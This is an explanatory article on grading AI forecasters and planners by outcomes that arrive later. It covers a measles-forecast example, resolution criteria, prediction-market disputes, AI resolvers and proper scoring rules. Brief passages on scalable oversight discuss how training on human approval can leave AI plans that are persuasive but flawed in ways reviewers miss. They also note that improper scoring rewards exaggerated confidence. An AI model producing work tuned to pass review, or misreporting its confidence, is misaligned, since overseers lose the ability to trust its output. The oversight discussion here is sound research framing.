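# Grading AI forecasts and plans by outcomes that arrive later

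## Why grade an AI by what happens later

Outcome grading means checking a forecast or a plan against what happens afterwards. The usual alternative is to ask somebody to read it and say whether it looks good. Weather services have long compared their forecasts with the weather. Researchers now do the same with AI systems, mainly because they have begun to produce work that is hard to judge by reading, such as probabilities for elections and epidemics, business strategies, and ten-year plans.

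Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in it. Further training turns them into assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that can answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks. An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a second program that leads it through a long research routine, as Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). The forecaster produces a probability and the reasons for it.

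Suppose an AI system advises an American health agency on measles in early June 2026. It gives a 60% chance that the country will count at least 4,000 cases by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of at least 10,000. It also proposes a ten-year campaign, starting before the autumn term, to offer the measles vaccine in every school district where fewer than 95% of children have had it. The outbreak in this example is real. US cases rose from 285 in 2024 to 2,289 in 2025, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2026). Vaccine coverage among kindergarteners had fallen from 95.2% to 92.5% in five years. Above roughly 95% coverage, community immunity protects most people.

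The agency's officials may not be able to tell from reading the adviser's memo whether its ten-year plan is good or bad but persuasive.

### What a reader can check

If the same system had written a formal mathematical proof, a proof-checking program could check it, often within seconds. If it had written software, the agency could run tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks of this kind crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though people do some of them well, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The troublesome ones are those on which human judgement errs systematically, and writing a ten-year vaccination plan is probably one of them.

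A forecast such as "at least 4,000 cases" has as clear an answer as any software test, but that answer does not exist yet in June, when the forecast is made.

The delay matters because of how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. In mathematics and coding, the reward arrives almost at once, so the model can try repeatedly. The ten-year campaign would not earn its full reward until 2036. A judge could grade it today instead, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss.

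Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot judge directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a definition from 2016, about making good use of limited human oversight, and another from 2022, about supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. The usual proposals break a hard judgement into easier ones, or have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because some of the smaller judgements stay hard and existing protocols have no good way of combining many uncertain pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is also no documented case of a leading AI lab using such a protocol in production. Outcome grading is another approach, in which graders wait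 to see what happens instead of having to judge the plan in advance.

### What a judge's opinion is worth

A good test of expert judges comes from outside AI. McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, followed more than 2,000 entrants in a Nigerian business plan competition. The plans averaged 13,000 words and came with spreadsheets. Judges who knew business and local conditions practised on sample plans, then typically spent 30 to 45 minutes marking each entry on ten criteria, including its overall promise. Three years later, the total marks had no detectable relation to the firms' survival, sales or profits. Among the winners, who received grants averaging almost $50,000, firms with higher marks tended to have more employees, but the link was weak and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for grant size.

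The marking was careful. An independent team re-marked 204 of the plans, and its average score was within 0.4 points of the original average, on a 100-point scale. The judges are also not solely to blame, because all these plans had survived an earlier screening and they had to tell good plans from slightly better ones. Even the best statistical models typically picked out only a fifth of the firms that ended up in the top tenth. Much of what determines how a firm does is probably not in its plan.

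AI-written proposals may also look better than they are. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took research ideas that expert reviewers had already scored, some from human researchers and some from a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and recruited 43 researchers to carry them out, at about 100 hours per idea. Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored higher on expected effectiveness, 6.0 to 4.8 on a ten-point scale. Once reviewers could see the experiments, the AI ideas fell to 4.1 and the human ones stayed at 4.8. The evidence for the larger drop is solid, but the final human lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, and the model is several generations old. The second set of scores is also still opinion, though the reviewers had seen the results.

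An AI judge is cheaper than a human panel and seems to assess writing much as people do. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), human raters and an AI judge separately marked the reasoning behind forecasts of 170 events, and their marks differed by an average of 0.42 points on a five-point scale. That makes the AI a fair substitute for a human reader, but it doesn't show that either can tell which forecasts will come true. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), which studies AI judges that rate investment memos before the returns are known, cites earlier findings that such judges favour longer and more confident writing whether or not the underlying judgement is sound. An investor who replaces human raters with an untested AI judge may therefore avoid the familiar inconsistency of human ratings but introduce a bias of unknown size.

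A cleverer judge would help only up to a point. In June, a second AI marking the measles adviser's memo has the same case counts, vaccination records and medical literature as the adviser. It can usefully catch wrong sums, missing sources and contradictions, but it can't determine how far the virus will spread in September. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training forecasting models with settled outcomes, describes the difference in terms of information. A judge's mark is based on what the forecaster already had and can pass on the judge's own biases, whereas an outcome adds evidence that neither of them had. The paper does use a language model to settle its questions, but that model only determines whether the event happened, using later news and without access to the forecast. It can misread the news, which adds errors of its own.

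### Tournaments and markets

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did much to bring this kind of grading to expert opinion. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) describes how Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock collected predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see whether they came true. In a 2005 book, he reported that the experts had done barely better than chimps throwing darts. Harford thinks experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and that checking whether their forecasts turn out right is one way to see past this.

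Tetlock's later work drew on forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same questions and the organisers score everyone once the answers are known. Some people showed real skill, and Tetlock called them superforecasters. Their record is now a human standard for AI systems. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) suggests that the best of these systems do about as well as top human forecasters.

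A prediction market gets its probabilities from betting. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 33 cents implies roughly a 33% chance. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) traces the theory to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people. The two big public markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, now handle billions of dollars a month, but little of that money goes to health questions. Kalshi's weekly Covid questions in 2021 averaged $8,000 each. One of them, on whether German cases would pass 35,000 in a week, stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and cases did pass that number.

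### Grading the measles forecast

For the adviser's forecast of at least 4,000 cases, grading takes six steps.

1. Fix the question. The agency writes down what will count as a yes and which source decides. Polymarket ran questions of this kind for 2026, and the wording on Polymarket Explorer's *Measles cases in US in 2026* accepts only confirmed cases on the CDC counter, whatever state agencies report.
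2. Record the forecast. The 60% goes into a log with its date, and nobody edits it afterwards.
3. Wait. The time between a forecast and its answer is the horizon, here about seven months.
4. Settle the outcome, a step that forecasters call resolution. CDC had 2,465 confirmed cases by 6 August. By mid-November the total had passed 5,400, according to CBS News' *The U.S. has lost measles elimination status*, so this question is heading for a yes. The one about 10,000 cases stays open until the year ends.
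5. Score it. A common formula is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The adviser gets (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. Lower is better, and a shrug of 50% always gets 0.25.
6. Compare the score with a baseline, a simple forecast that anyone could have used instead. In early June Kalshi's price for at least 4,000 cases was 33%, on the copy of its prices in ClearMarket's *Measles cases, 2026* (2026). That scores (0.33 − 1)², or about 0.45, so the adviser beat the market.

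The choice of baseline matters a lot. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the 2025 total was the highest since 1991, so no year from 1992 to 2025 came close to 4,000 cases. A forecaster who used only past frequency might have said 1% and scored 0.98. Beating that forecaster in June would take little skill, because well over a thousand cases had already been counted.

Real measles models badly underpredicted this same outbreak. Gondim, Chukwu and colleagues (2026), in *Insights on United States cumulative measles cases during the 2026 outbreak*, fitted four statistical models to US counts up to 2025 and held back 2026 as a test. Three of the models fitted the past closely, missing the running total by about 65 cases on average, and implied about 91 cases for all of 2026. The fourth fitted the past much worse, missing by 341 cases on average, and implied about 398 for the year. The US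 had already counted 1,814 cases by 1 May.

Anyone who chose among the four models by how well they fit the record would have picked one of the three worst. Results from part of one year are weak evidence about the models themselves, and when the researchers repeated the exercise for each year from 2016 to 2025, neither kind was clearly better. Still, there was no sign of so large an error in the close fit.

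### Four difficulties

People often have to make decisions before a forecast or plan can be graded. Catch-up vaccination efforts in southern Nigeria generally come one to three years apart, so *Routine immunization intensification, vaccination campaigns, and measles transmission in Southern Nigeria* tests its forecasts over a three-year horizon. The adviser's campaign runs for ten years.

Chance can make a forecast look better or worse than it was. In August 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, and she lost by less than half a percentage point. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara wrote that "5% is not 0%", as quoted in Grigera Naón's *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (2026).

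Outcomes seldom provide a good test of forecasts about rare events. The adviser's 5% chance of 10,000 cases may be the most important number in its memo, yet even in 1991 there were only 9,643 cases, and a total below 10,000 this year would be almost as likely if the true chance were 5% as if it were 0.5%.

If the agency runs the campaign, nobody can observe the same years without it. New Mexico's 2025 outbreak stopped at 99 cases, with a 55% increase in vaccine uptake, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak* (2026). We would need simulations, such as those in *Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times for outbreaks*, to estimate how many cases a slower response would have allowed.

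## Writing a question and deciding how it came out

A health official might reasonably ask, "Will there be a serious measles outbreak?", but nobody could grade the answer. The question doesn't specify a country or a date, and "serious" might mean thousands of cases, a few deaths or one hospital running out of beds. An adviser who said 60% could therefore claim to have been about right in almost any year.

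To make the question gradable, the agency has to write resolution criteria, the rules on what counts as yes, what counts as no and which sources decide. In June 2026 it might have written these:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | Confirmed measles cases in the United States, visitors included. Suspected and probable cases do not count. |
| Threshold | At least 4,000, so exactly 4,000 is a yes. |
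| Deadline | Cases that the CDC assigns to 2026, as its measles page shows them at noon Eastern time on 1 March 2027. |
| Source | That page only, whatever newspapers or state agencies report. |
| Fallback | If the page is gone or out of date, the sum of the state health departments' confirmed totals for 2026, read on 1 June 2027. |
| Edge cases | If the CDC changes its definition of a confirmed case, its published total still decides. Later revisions change nothing. |
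| Cancellation | If the fallback applies and more than five states have no full-year total by 1 June, the agency cancels the question and nobody gets a score. |

The question has one deadline for the cases and a later one for the count, because reports of December cases can arrive in January. Late reporting led to a dispute over a Polymarket question on whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any before 31 May 2026. Traders argued that the company had sold in time, but its filing came out after the deadline and the market settled as no, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026).

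A question needs a time zone as well as a date when a few hours could change the answer. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) describes a $115 million market on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February. On 3 March the market still had not paid anyone, because traders were arguing about the timeline of the attack. Midnight in Tehran comes eight and a half hours before midnight in New York, so the deadline for such a question depends on which city's time is used.

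Sources disappear more often than one might expect. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, lost one question because a US government shutdown stopped the data collection it relied on. The law firm Steptoe advises prediction markets to test their rules against edge cases, such as a surprise appearance or partial participation, before trading opens. This helps, but nobody can list every edge case in advance.

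### Disputes over wording

In January 2026 US special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that killed 75 people. Polymarket had taken more than $10.5 million in bets on whether the United States would invade Venezuela that year. Its rules required a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", as Quartz reported, and the company ruled that a mission to capture Maduro and leave did not qualify. President Trump had said that the US would "run" the country, but Polymarket did not think this was enough on its own. Some traders accused it of redefining a common word after the fact. The definition was narrower than the headline and depended on intent, which a resolver (whoever applies the criteria) has to infer rather than observe.

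Traders bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would appear in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, but they had no agreed definition of a suit. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called that a suit, and others said that a suit needs matching pieces or a tie. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the trading volume at over $200 million. Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA voted on the question and decided that the answer was no. A sentence in the question on whether the jacket and trousers had to match would probably have prevented most of the dispute.

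Kalshi had defined "performance" when the rapper Cardi B appeared in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. Its rules excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments." She danced and mouthed the lyrics without a microphone. Kalshi decided it could not tell from the broadcast whether she had sung, so the definition did not settle the question. It used a clause that gives it sole discretion over ambiguities and settled at the last traded price, so yes contracts paid 26 cents and no contracts paid 74. Polymarket, which had its own rules, counted her live presence as a performance and paid yes in full. Steptoe reports that one Kalshi trader complained to the federal regulator and asked for about $3,700.

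A forecaster who gave a 90% chance that Cardi B would perform would have received an excellent score on one platform and no clear grade on the other.

In June 2026, a dispute over a Polymarket contract on Iran centered on the meaning of "permanent". The contract would resolve yes if the US and Iran reached a "permanent peace deal" by June 15. The agreement had to show that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", and temporary deals did not count. In mid-June the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding that declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations but gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Two days after the deadline, Trump told reporters that if he didn't like it, the US would go back to dropping bombs.

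Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* describes a second gap, over timing. The rules required an official signing or an unequivocal public confirmation by both governments. The losing traders say nobody signed until 17 June, while the other side relied on the public statements. UMA holders voted yes on the contract, which had $177 million in trading volume.

### How a token vote works

Polymarket does not normally decide contested markets itself. It uses UMA, short for Universal Market Access, a system outside the company that runs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the process from Polymarket's records up to the end of November 2025. On its recent contracts it usually goes like this:

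1. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, a deposit that backs the claim.
2. Others have a fixed time to object, from two hours to two days. If nobody does, the proposal stands and the market pays out.
3. A first objection cancels the proposal, and the system asks for a new one.
4. A second objection sends the question to a vote, which takes two to four days. People who have staked UMA tokens (locked them up as a deposit) get one vote per token and argue the case on Discord, a chat service.
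5. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. The result can be yes, no, an even split or "too early", which means that the rules do not yet allow an answer.

Few questions are disputed or reach a vote. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, reports disputes for about 1.5% of proposals. Wen and colleagues counted markets instead, and found 558 disputed among 140,582 records, or about 0.4%. Polymarket said that only 0.21% of markets reached a vote in the year to May 2026, according to *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), an investigation for Barron's.

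Many votes are also routine. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 54% of 3,323 UMA votes ended as "too early", which usually means that somebody proposed an outcome too soon. But these low rates average over many small, simple markets. The contracts that went to a vote in April 2026 had a combined trading volume of more than $1 billion, according to Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes*. Anyone who picks forecast questions for their importance should expect problems with more than 1% of them.

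The main criticism is that a few people dominate the votes. Outlook Money reports that a Bloomberg analysis found nine wallets (crypto accounts) cast about half of all UMA votes on Polymarket questions over three years. One trader who lost in the Iran market calculated that seven holders had 50.3% of the votes there and all voted yes.

Some voters have also bet on the answer. In a random sample of 50 contested markets, Devor found voters with live bets in 36, and in every case they voted the way they had bet. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal found a direct stake in only about one dispute in five. The two analyses may have covered different periods or defined a stake differently, but even the lower figure is high, since a stake like this would disqualify a juror.

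A Polymarket market from March 2025 on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April resolved to yes, although no qualifying agreement existed. Somebody proposed yes, and the vote upheld it after a large UMA holder cast many yes votes. Polymarket conceded that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds. Liu and colleagues point out that when the vote is final, nothing outside it can correct a manipulated result.

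UMA's defenders reply that cheating is expensive because voters who end up in the minority lose tokens. Its founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any of the outcomes in question. A prominent voter whom a UMA group had removed over manipulation allegations told the Journal that the choice is between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". Polymarket argues that an open vote is more accountable than one company deciding alone.

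The penalty argument is weaker than it looks because the system penalises voters for disagreeing with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. When a few wallets hold half the votes, a voter's safest course may be to guess how those wallets will vote. All UMA tokens together were worth roughly $46 million in May 2026, so a big enough market could in principle make it profitable to buy the vote. However, trading volume overstates what an attacker could win. Lambur's point also holds for most disputes, where the honest answer is obvious and the large holders vote for it.

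The platform also influences the vote. In March 2026 Polymarket had a market on whether Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, that month. Trump said he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. A voter with about a tenth of the votes announced a yes vote, and the price climbed to 96.5%. Polymarket then declared that there was no "consensus of credible reporting", dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as no. Nechepurenko found clarifications like this on only 1,350 of 185,550 questions, mostly after the question had opened but before anyone proposed an answer. A log of forecasts should therefore record which version of the rules applied when each forecast was made.

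### Staff, voters or AI models

Kalshi's own staff settle its markets by checking the outcome against sources named in the contract, and a review committee decides unclear cases. This is quick, and it is clear who is responsible. Kalshi told Devor that it avoids disputes by writing contracts with "provisions for all possible event scenarios", but the Cardi B case is hard to reconcile with that claim. This method also gives one company the final say and requires its staff to look at every market.

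AI models could do the routine checking much more cheaply. Kota gave three models from different developers the same search results for 1,189 settled Kalshi questions and asked what had happened. The best single model matched Kalshi's ruling 82.4% of the time. Combining the three models' votes, weighted by confidence, raised this to 83.4%. The gain was small because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When the models debated, agreement with Kalshi fell to about 76%, because confident wrong answers led other models to abandon correct ones.

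Agreement among the models was still useful. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they matched Kalshi 97.9% of the time, which implies about 71% on the rest. Kota suggests settling the first group automatically and sending the others to people. Accuracy also varied by subject. It was above 92% on sports and finance but below 67% on cryptocurrency and company questions.

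Contested cases are a harder test. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed markets that UMA had since settled, and told them to search only for information from before the vote. The models' answers matched the vote in 71% to 90% of cases, with DeepSeek V3.1 highest and a search version of GPT-4o lowest. These rates are respectable, but they measure agreement with the voters, so a model that correctly said no to the minerals deal would be marked wrong. Prompt instructions also don't reliably keep models from using later information, and some of the models may have read about the results.

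Wen and colleagues also asked four of the five models to predict which markets would end in a dispute. Given only the rules and dates, and equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from messy events and that unclear wording is not the decisive cause. They may be underestimating the role of wording, because rules can have gaps that no reader notices in advance. "Suit" seemed clear until Zelensky wore the disputed jacket.

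### Letting AI write the questions

Testing an AI forecaster properly takes hundreds of questions, and people write them slowly. Bosse and colleagues, at the forecasting company FutureSearch, built a system that writes and settles the questions automatically. It starts from news articles and company forecasts. One AI agent searches the web and proposes rough questions, and another adds precise criteria. Web access was essential, because without it the models wrote questions about events such as a 2025 space mission that had already moved to 2026. Other agents then rate each question for quality, for ambiguity and for whether an AI could settle it later. The system keeps only the questions that get top marks on all three.

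In autumn 2025 the system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. In January 2026 three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and another agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, stepped in when they disagreed.

A human forecaster then settled a random 100 of the questions by hand, taking about 13 minutes on each, and found that the system had made four mistakes. It answered yes instead of no once, answered no instead of yes once, and answered two questions it should have cancelled. The paper's estimated error rate of 4.9% comes from adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct answer to the sample, (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), a standard way to stop small samples from looking too certain. The plausible range is wide, from 1.6% to 9.8%.

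Three questions needed cancelling, which by the same method gives an estimate of 3.9%. Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts without betting money, has historically cancelled about 8% of its questions. FutureSearch takes this as a sign that its questions are at least as good as human ones, and they may well be. But the range for its estimate runs up to 8.4%, and its questions all closed within three months, so their sources had less time to disappear than those for a question open for years.

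The automatic resolver rarely cancels questions that have no answer. It cancelled 5 of the 1,499 questions, while the hand-checked sample suggests that nearly 60 had no answer. The Gemini agents alone would have cancelled none, because they tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Each time the resolver answers a question it should have cancelled, some forecaster gets an undeserved score. As a precaution that takes little effort, a person can check a random sample and every question on which the agents disagree.

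### The letter and the spirit

When the criteria leave a gap, the resolver can follow their exact wording or what the asker evidently meant. Polymarket's documentation says that the rules, not the title, determine how a question resolves, but also that clarifications should not change the question's basic intent. Wording and intent arguably conflicted in the questions about Venezuela and Iran.

The main argument for resolving a question by its literal wording is fairness to forecasters. They gave a probability for that wording, and a forecaster who noticed that a quick raid would not count as an invasion deserves the credit. People who follow the wording are also more likely to reach the same answer than people who guess at its purpose. And a resolver with a stake in the result, or just a strong opinion, has less room to distort it.

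However, a strict reading of a question can reward skill at reading contracts more than knowledge of the world. Most people who use a forecast read only the headline, and an official who relaxed after seeing "US invasion of Venezuela: 5%" would have been unprepared for commandos in Caracas. The word "permanent" in the Iran memorandum satisfied the voters, but the fighting had resumed by the time Calcalist reported on the dispute.

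For grading an adviser, the better default is probably to follow the literal wording of the criteria. The criteria should also include a sentence stating the question's purpose, for the resolver to use only where the rules don't cover what happened. The resolver should not see the forecasts before deciding. If a case remains doubtful, the agency can score it both ways and check whether the adviser's standing changes, which a market with real payouts can't do. Cancelling the question is easier, but the questions that the rules fail to settle are often the ones where something surprising happened, and cancelling drops them from the adviser's record.

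Even perfect criteria may miss what the asker wanted to know. The official who asked about a "serious" outbreak may have been thinking of hospital beds. Four thousand cases could come from one outbreak that overwhelms a city or from hundreds of small clusters that hardly trouble anyone, and the answer to the question above would be yes in both cases. The agency can get closer to the official's concern by asking several questions, say on deaths, hospital admissions and the largest count in any one state. Some concerns, such as whether parents are losing trust in the vaccine, will still have no good source. A filter like FutureSearch's, which keeps only questions that an AI agent can almost certainly settle, would remove most questions about them.

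## Choosing a rule for scoring probabilities

Once a resolver has settled the measles question, the agency can score the adviser's 60% forecast. The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so the adviser's gap of 0.40 gave a score of 0.16. Using the plain gap would be simpler, but an adviser graded that way would do better by exaggerating.

Glenn Brier, who worked on weather statistics, proposed the squared rule in 1950. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly. In 1956, John McCarthy clearly stated the general idea, which statisticians now call strict properness. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. If another report can tie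 with the honest one for the best expected score, the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

### Why honesty wins under the Brier score

Suppose an event has a true probability q and the forecaster reports p. The event happens with probability q, and the score is then (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

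The forecaster has no control over q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so no other report is as good as the honest one. Nobody needs to know q to use the rule, and the argument also holds if q is just what the forecaster believes. The argument assumes that publishing the forecast doesn't change q.

With q = 0.7, four common measures treat three possible reports like this:

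| Report | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 | 70% |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, forecasts of 90% and 50% have the same expected penalty under the Brier score. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, doesn't distinguish a forecast of 70% from one of 90%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists several papers on AI forecasters that report accuracy, and accepts it as a sanity check but never as the main measure.

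Absolute error is a bad scoring rule because it rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and reports a probability of p, the expected error is 0.7 − 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 1, so the forecaster minimizes the expected error by claiming certainty.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, an early version of an influential 2007 article, studied 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The typical error was 3.30 millibars but the typical spread among the runs was only 2.13, so the stated uncertainty needed widening. They looked for the multiplier on the spread that gave the best average score under each of several rules. Under four proper rules, the best multipliers were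 between 1.62 and 2.41. Under the linear score, which for a yes-or-no question is absolute error reversed so that higher is better, the best multiplier was 0.05. Using it would have made forecasts that were already too confident twenty times narrower.

### The log score

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The adviser's 60% earns ln 0.6, or −0.51, if the answer is yes. An honest forecaster expects q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and one who reports p expects q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The difference is what misreporting costs:

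q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is never negative because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. The negative of the divergence, q ln(p/q) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), is therefore at most (p − q) + (q − p) = 0, with equality only when p = q. So the log score is strictly proper too. In the example with q = 0.7, reporting 0.9 worsens the expected score by 0.15.

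The Brier and log scores differ most near 0 and 1. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 0.9998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who said 0% gets a log score of minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however good their later forecasts are.

Some researchers avoid this by setting a floor under the probabilities. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALPHABET*, a paper on training a language model to forecast, that the log score with a floor is no longer exactly proper. With a floor at 1%, reports of 0.3% and 0% get the same score, so a forecaster who believes 0.3% has no reason to report it rather than 0%.

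### Scores for quantities

The agency may care about the number of measles cases as well as whether it reaches 4,000. It could ask a separate question at every possible threshold and add up the Brier scores. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does this in one step:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the total will be x or less, y is the actual total, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the total was x or less and 0 if not.

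Suppose the adviser gives equal chances to 4,000 and 6,000 cases, and the count turns out to be 6,000. (A real forecast would spread over many more values.) For each threshold between those numbers, the adviser gave a 50% chance that the count would be no higher, but it was. Each of these 2,000 thresholds adds 0.25 to the score, for a total of 500 cases. A rival who forecast 5,000 is wrong with full confidence at 1,000 thresholds and scores 1,000 cases. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so the agency can compare a point forecast with a probabilistic one.

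The log score also works for quantities, but it gives no credit for near misses because it depends only on the probability, or probability density, that the forecaster gave to the exact value that occurred. If there are 6,000 cases, two forecasters who gave that number the same small chance get the same log score, even if one put the rest of the probability near 5,900 and the other near 500. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that scientific conclusions should be judged this way. Gneiting and Raftery call the view debatable, and weather forecasters mostly use the CRPS. A forecast used to plan hospital beds should surely get some credit for a near miss.

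Advisers often give only a range. Gneiting and Raftery's interval score, where lower is better, is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the size of the miss. A 90% range of 3,500 to 7,000 scores 3,500 if the total falls inside it and 3,500 + 20 × 500 = 13,500 if the total is 7,500.

Counting how often ranges contain the outcome isn't enough to grade them. Gneiting and Raftery simulated three ways of making 95% ranges, using 100,000 forecasts each, and all three contained the outcome about 95% of the time. Judged by that count and by average width, the best method was one whose ranges shrank to a single point exactly when the outcome was most uncertain. Its average penalty was 10.64, against 9.55 for the ordinary method.

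### Calibration and telling cases apart

An average Brier score combines several things that the agency may want to know separately. To split it, group the forecasts by stated probability and work out how often the events in each group happened. Then

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is large when the forecaster gives high numbers to events that happen and low numbers to events that don't. Meteorologists call it "resolution", which is confusing here because the word also means settling a question. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency. It depends only on the questions.

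Researchers often report calibration by itself, and Paleka and colleagues have a good example of why this can mislead. A conclave of 100 cardinals will elect one of them pope, and a test asks about each cardinal in turn. One forecaster knows nothing about any of them and says 1% every time. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. Added up over the 100 questions, their scores are:

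| | Says 1% for everyone | Picks five front-runners |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.05 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.19 |
| Uncertainty | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Total Brier score | 0.99 | 0.85 |

An ignorant forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, because 1% of them did. A better-informed forecaster who gives each of five front-runners a 10% chance looks miscalibrated, because 20% of them won. This is partly because only one cardinal can become pope, so the frequency among five front-runners can only be 0% or 20%. The Brier score still rates the better-informed forecast as better.

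The reverse case is a forecaster with excellent discrimination and very poor calibration. The statistician Leonard Savage described one in 1971, in a passage that appears in Sono's *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006), a Japanese commentary on the practical part of Savage's paper. Savage's "perfect fool" always gives a very small probability to what actually happens and to nothing else. The fool would score very badly, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use the forecasts as if they came from an omniscient source.

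An agency can often fix poor calibration by adjusting the forecaster's numbers if the errors are stable, but it can't add knowledge the forecaster never had. Savage warned that experts who suspect a client of correcting their forecasts may adjust them in advance, starting a harmful escalation of corrections on both sides.

### Which rule to use

Every strictly proper scoring rule ranks a perfect forecaster first. Two such rules can order imperfect forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that this remains true with unlimited data.

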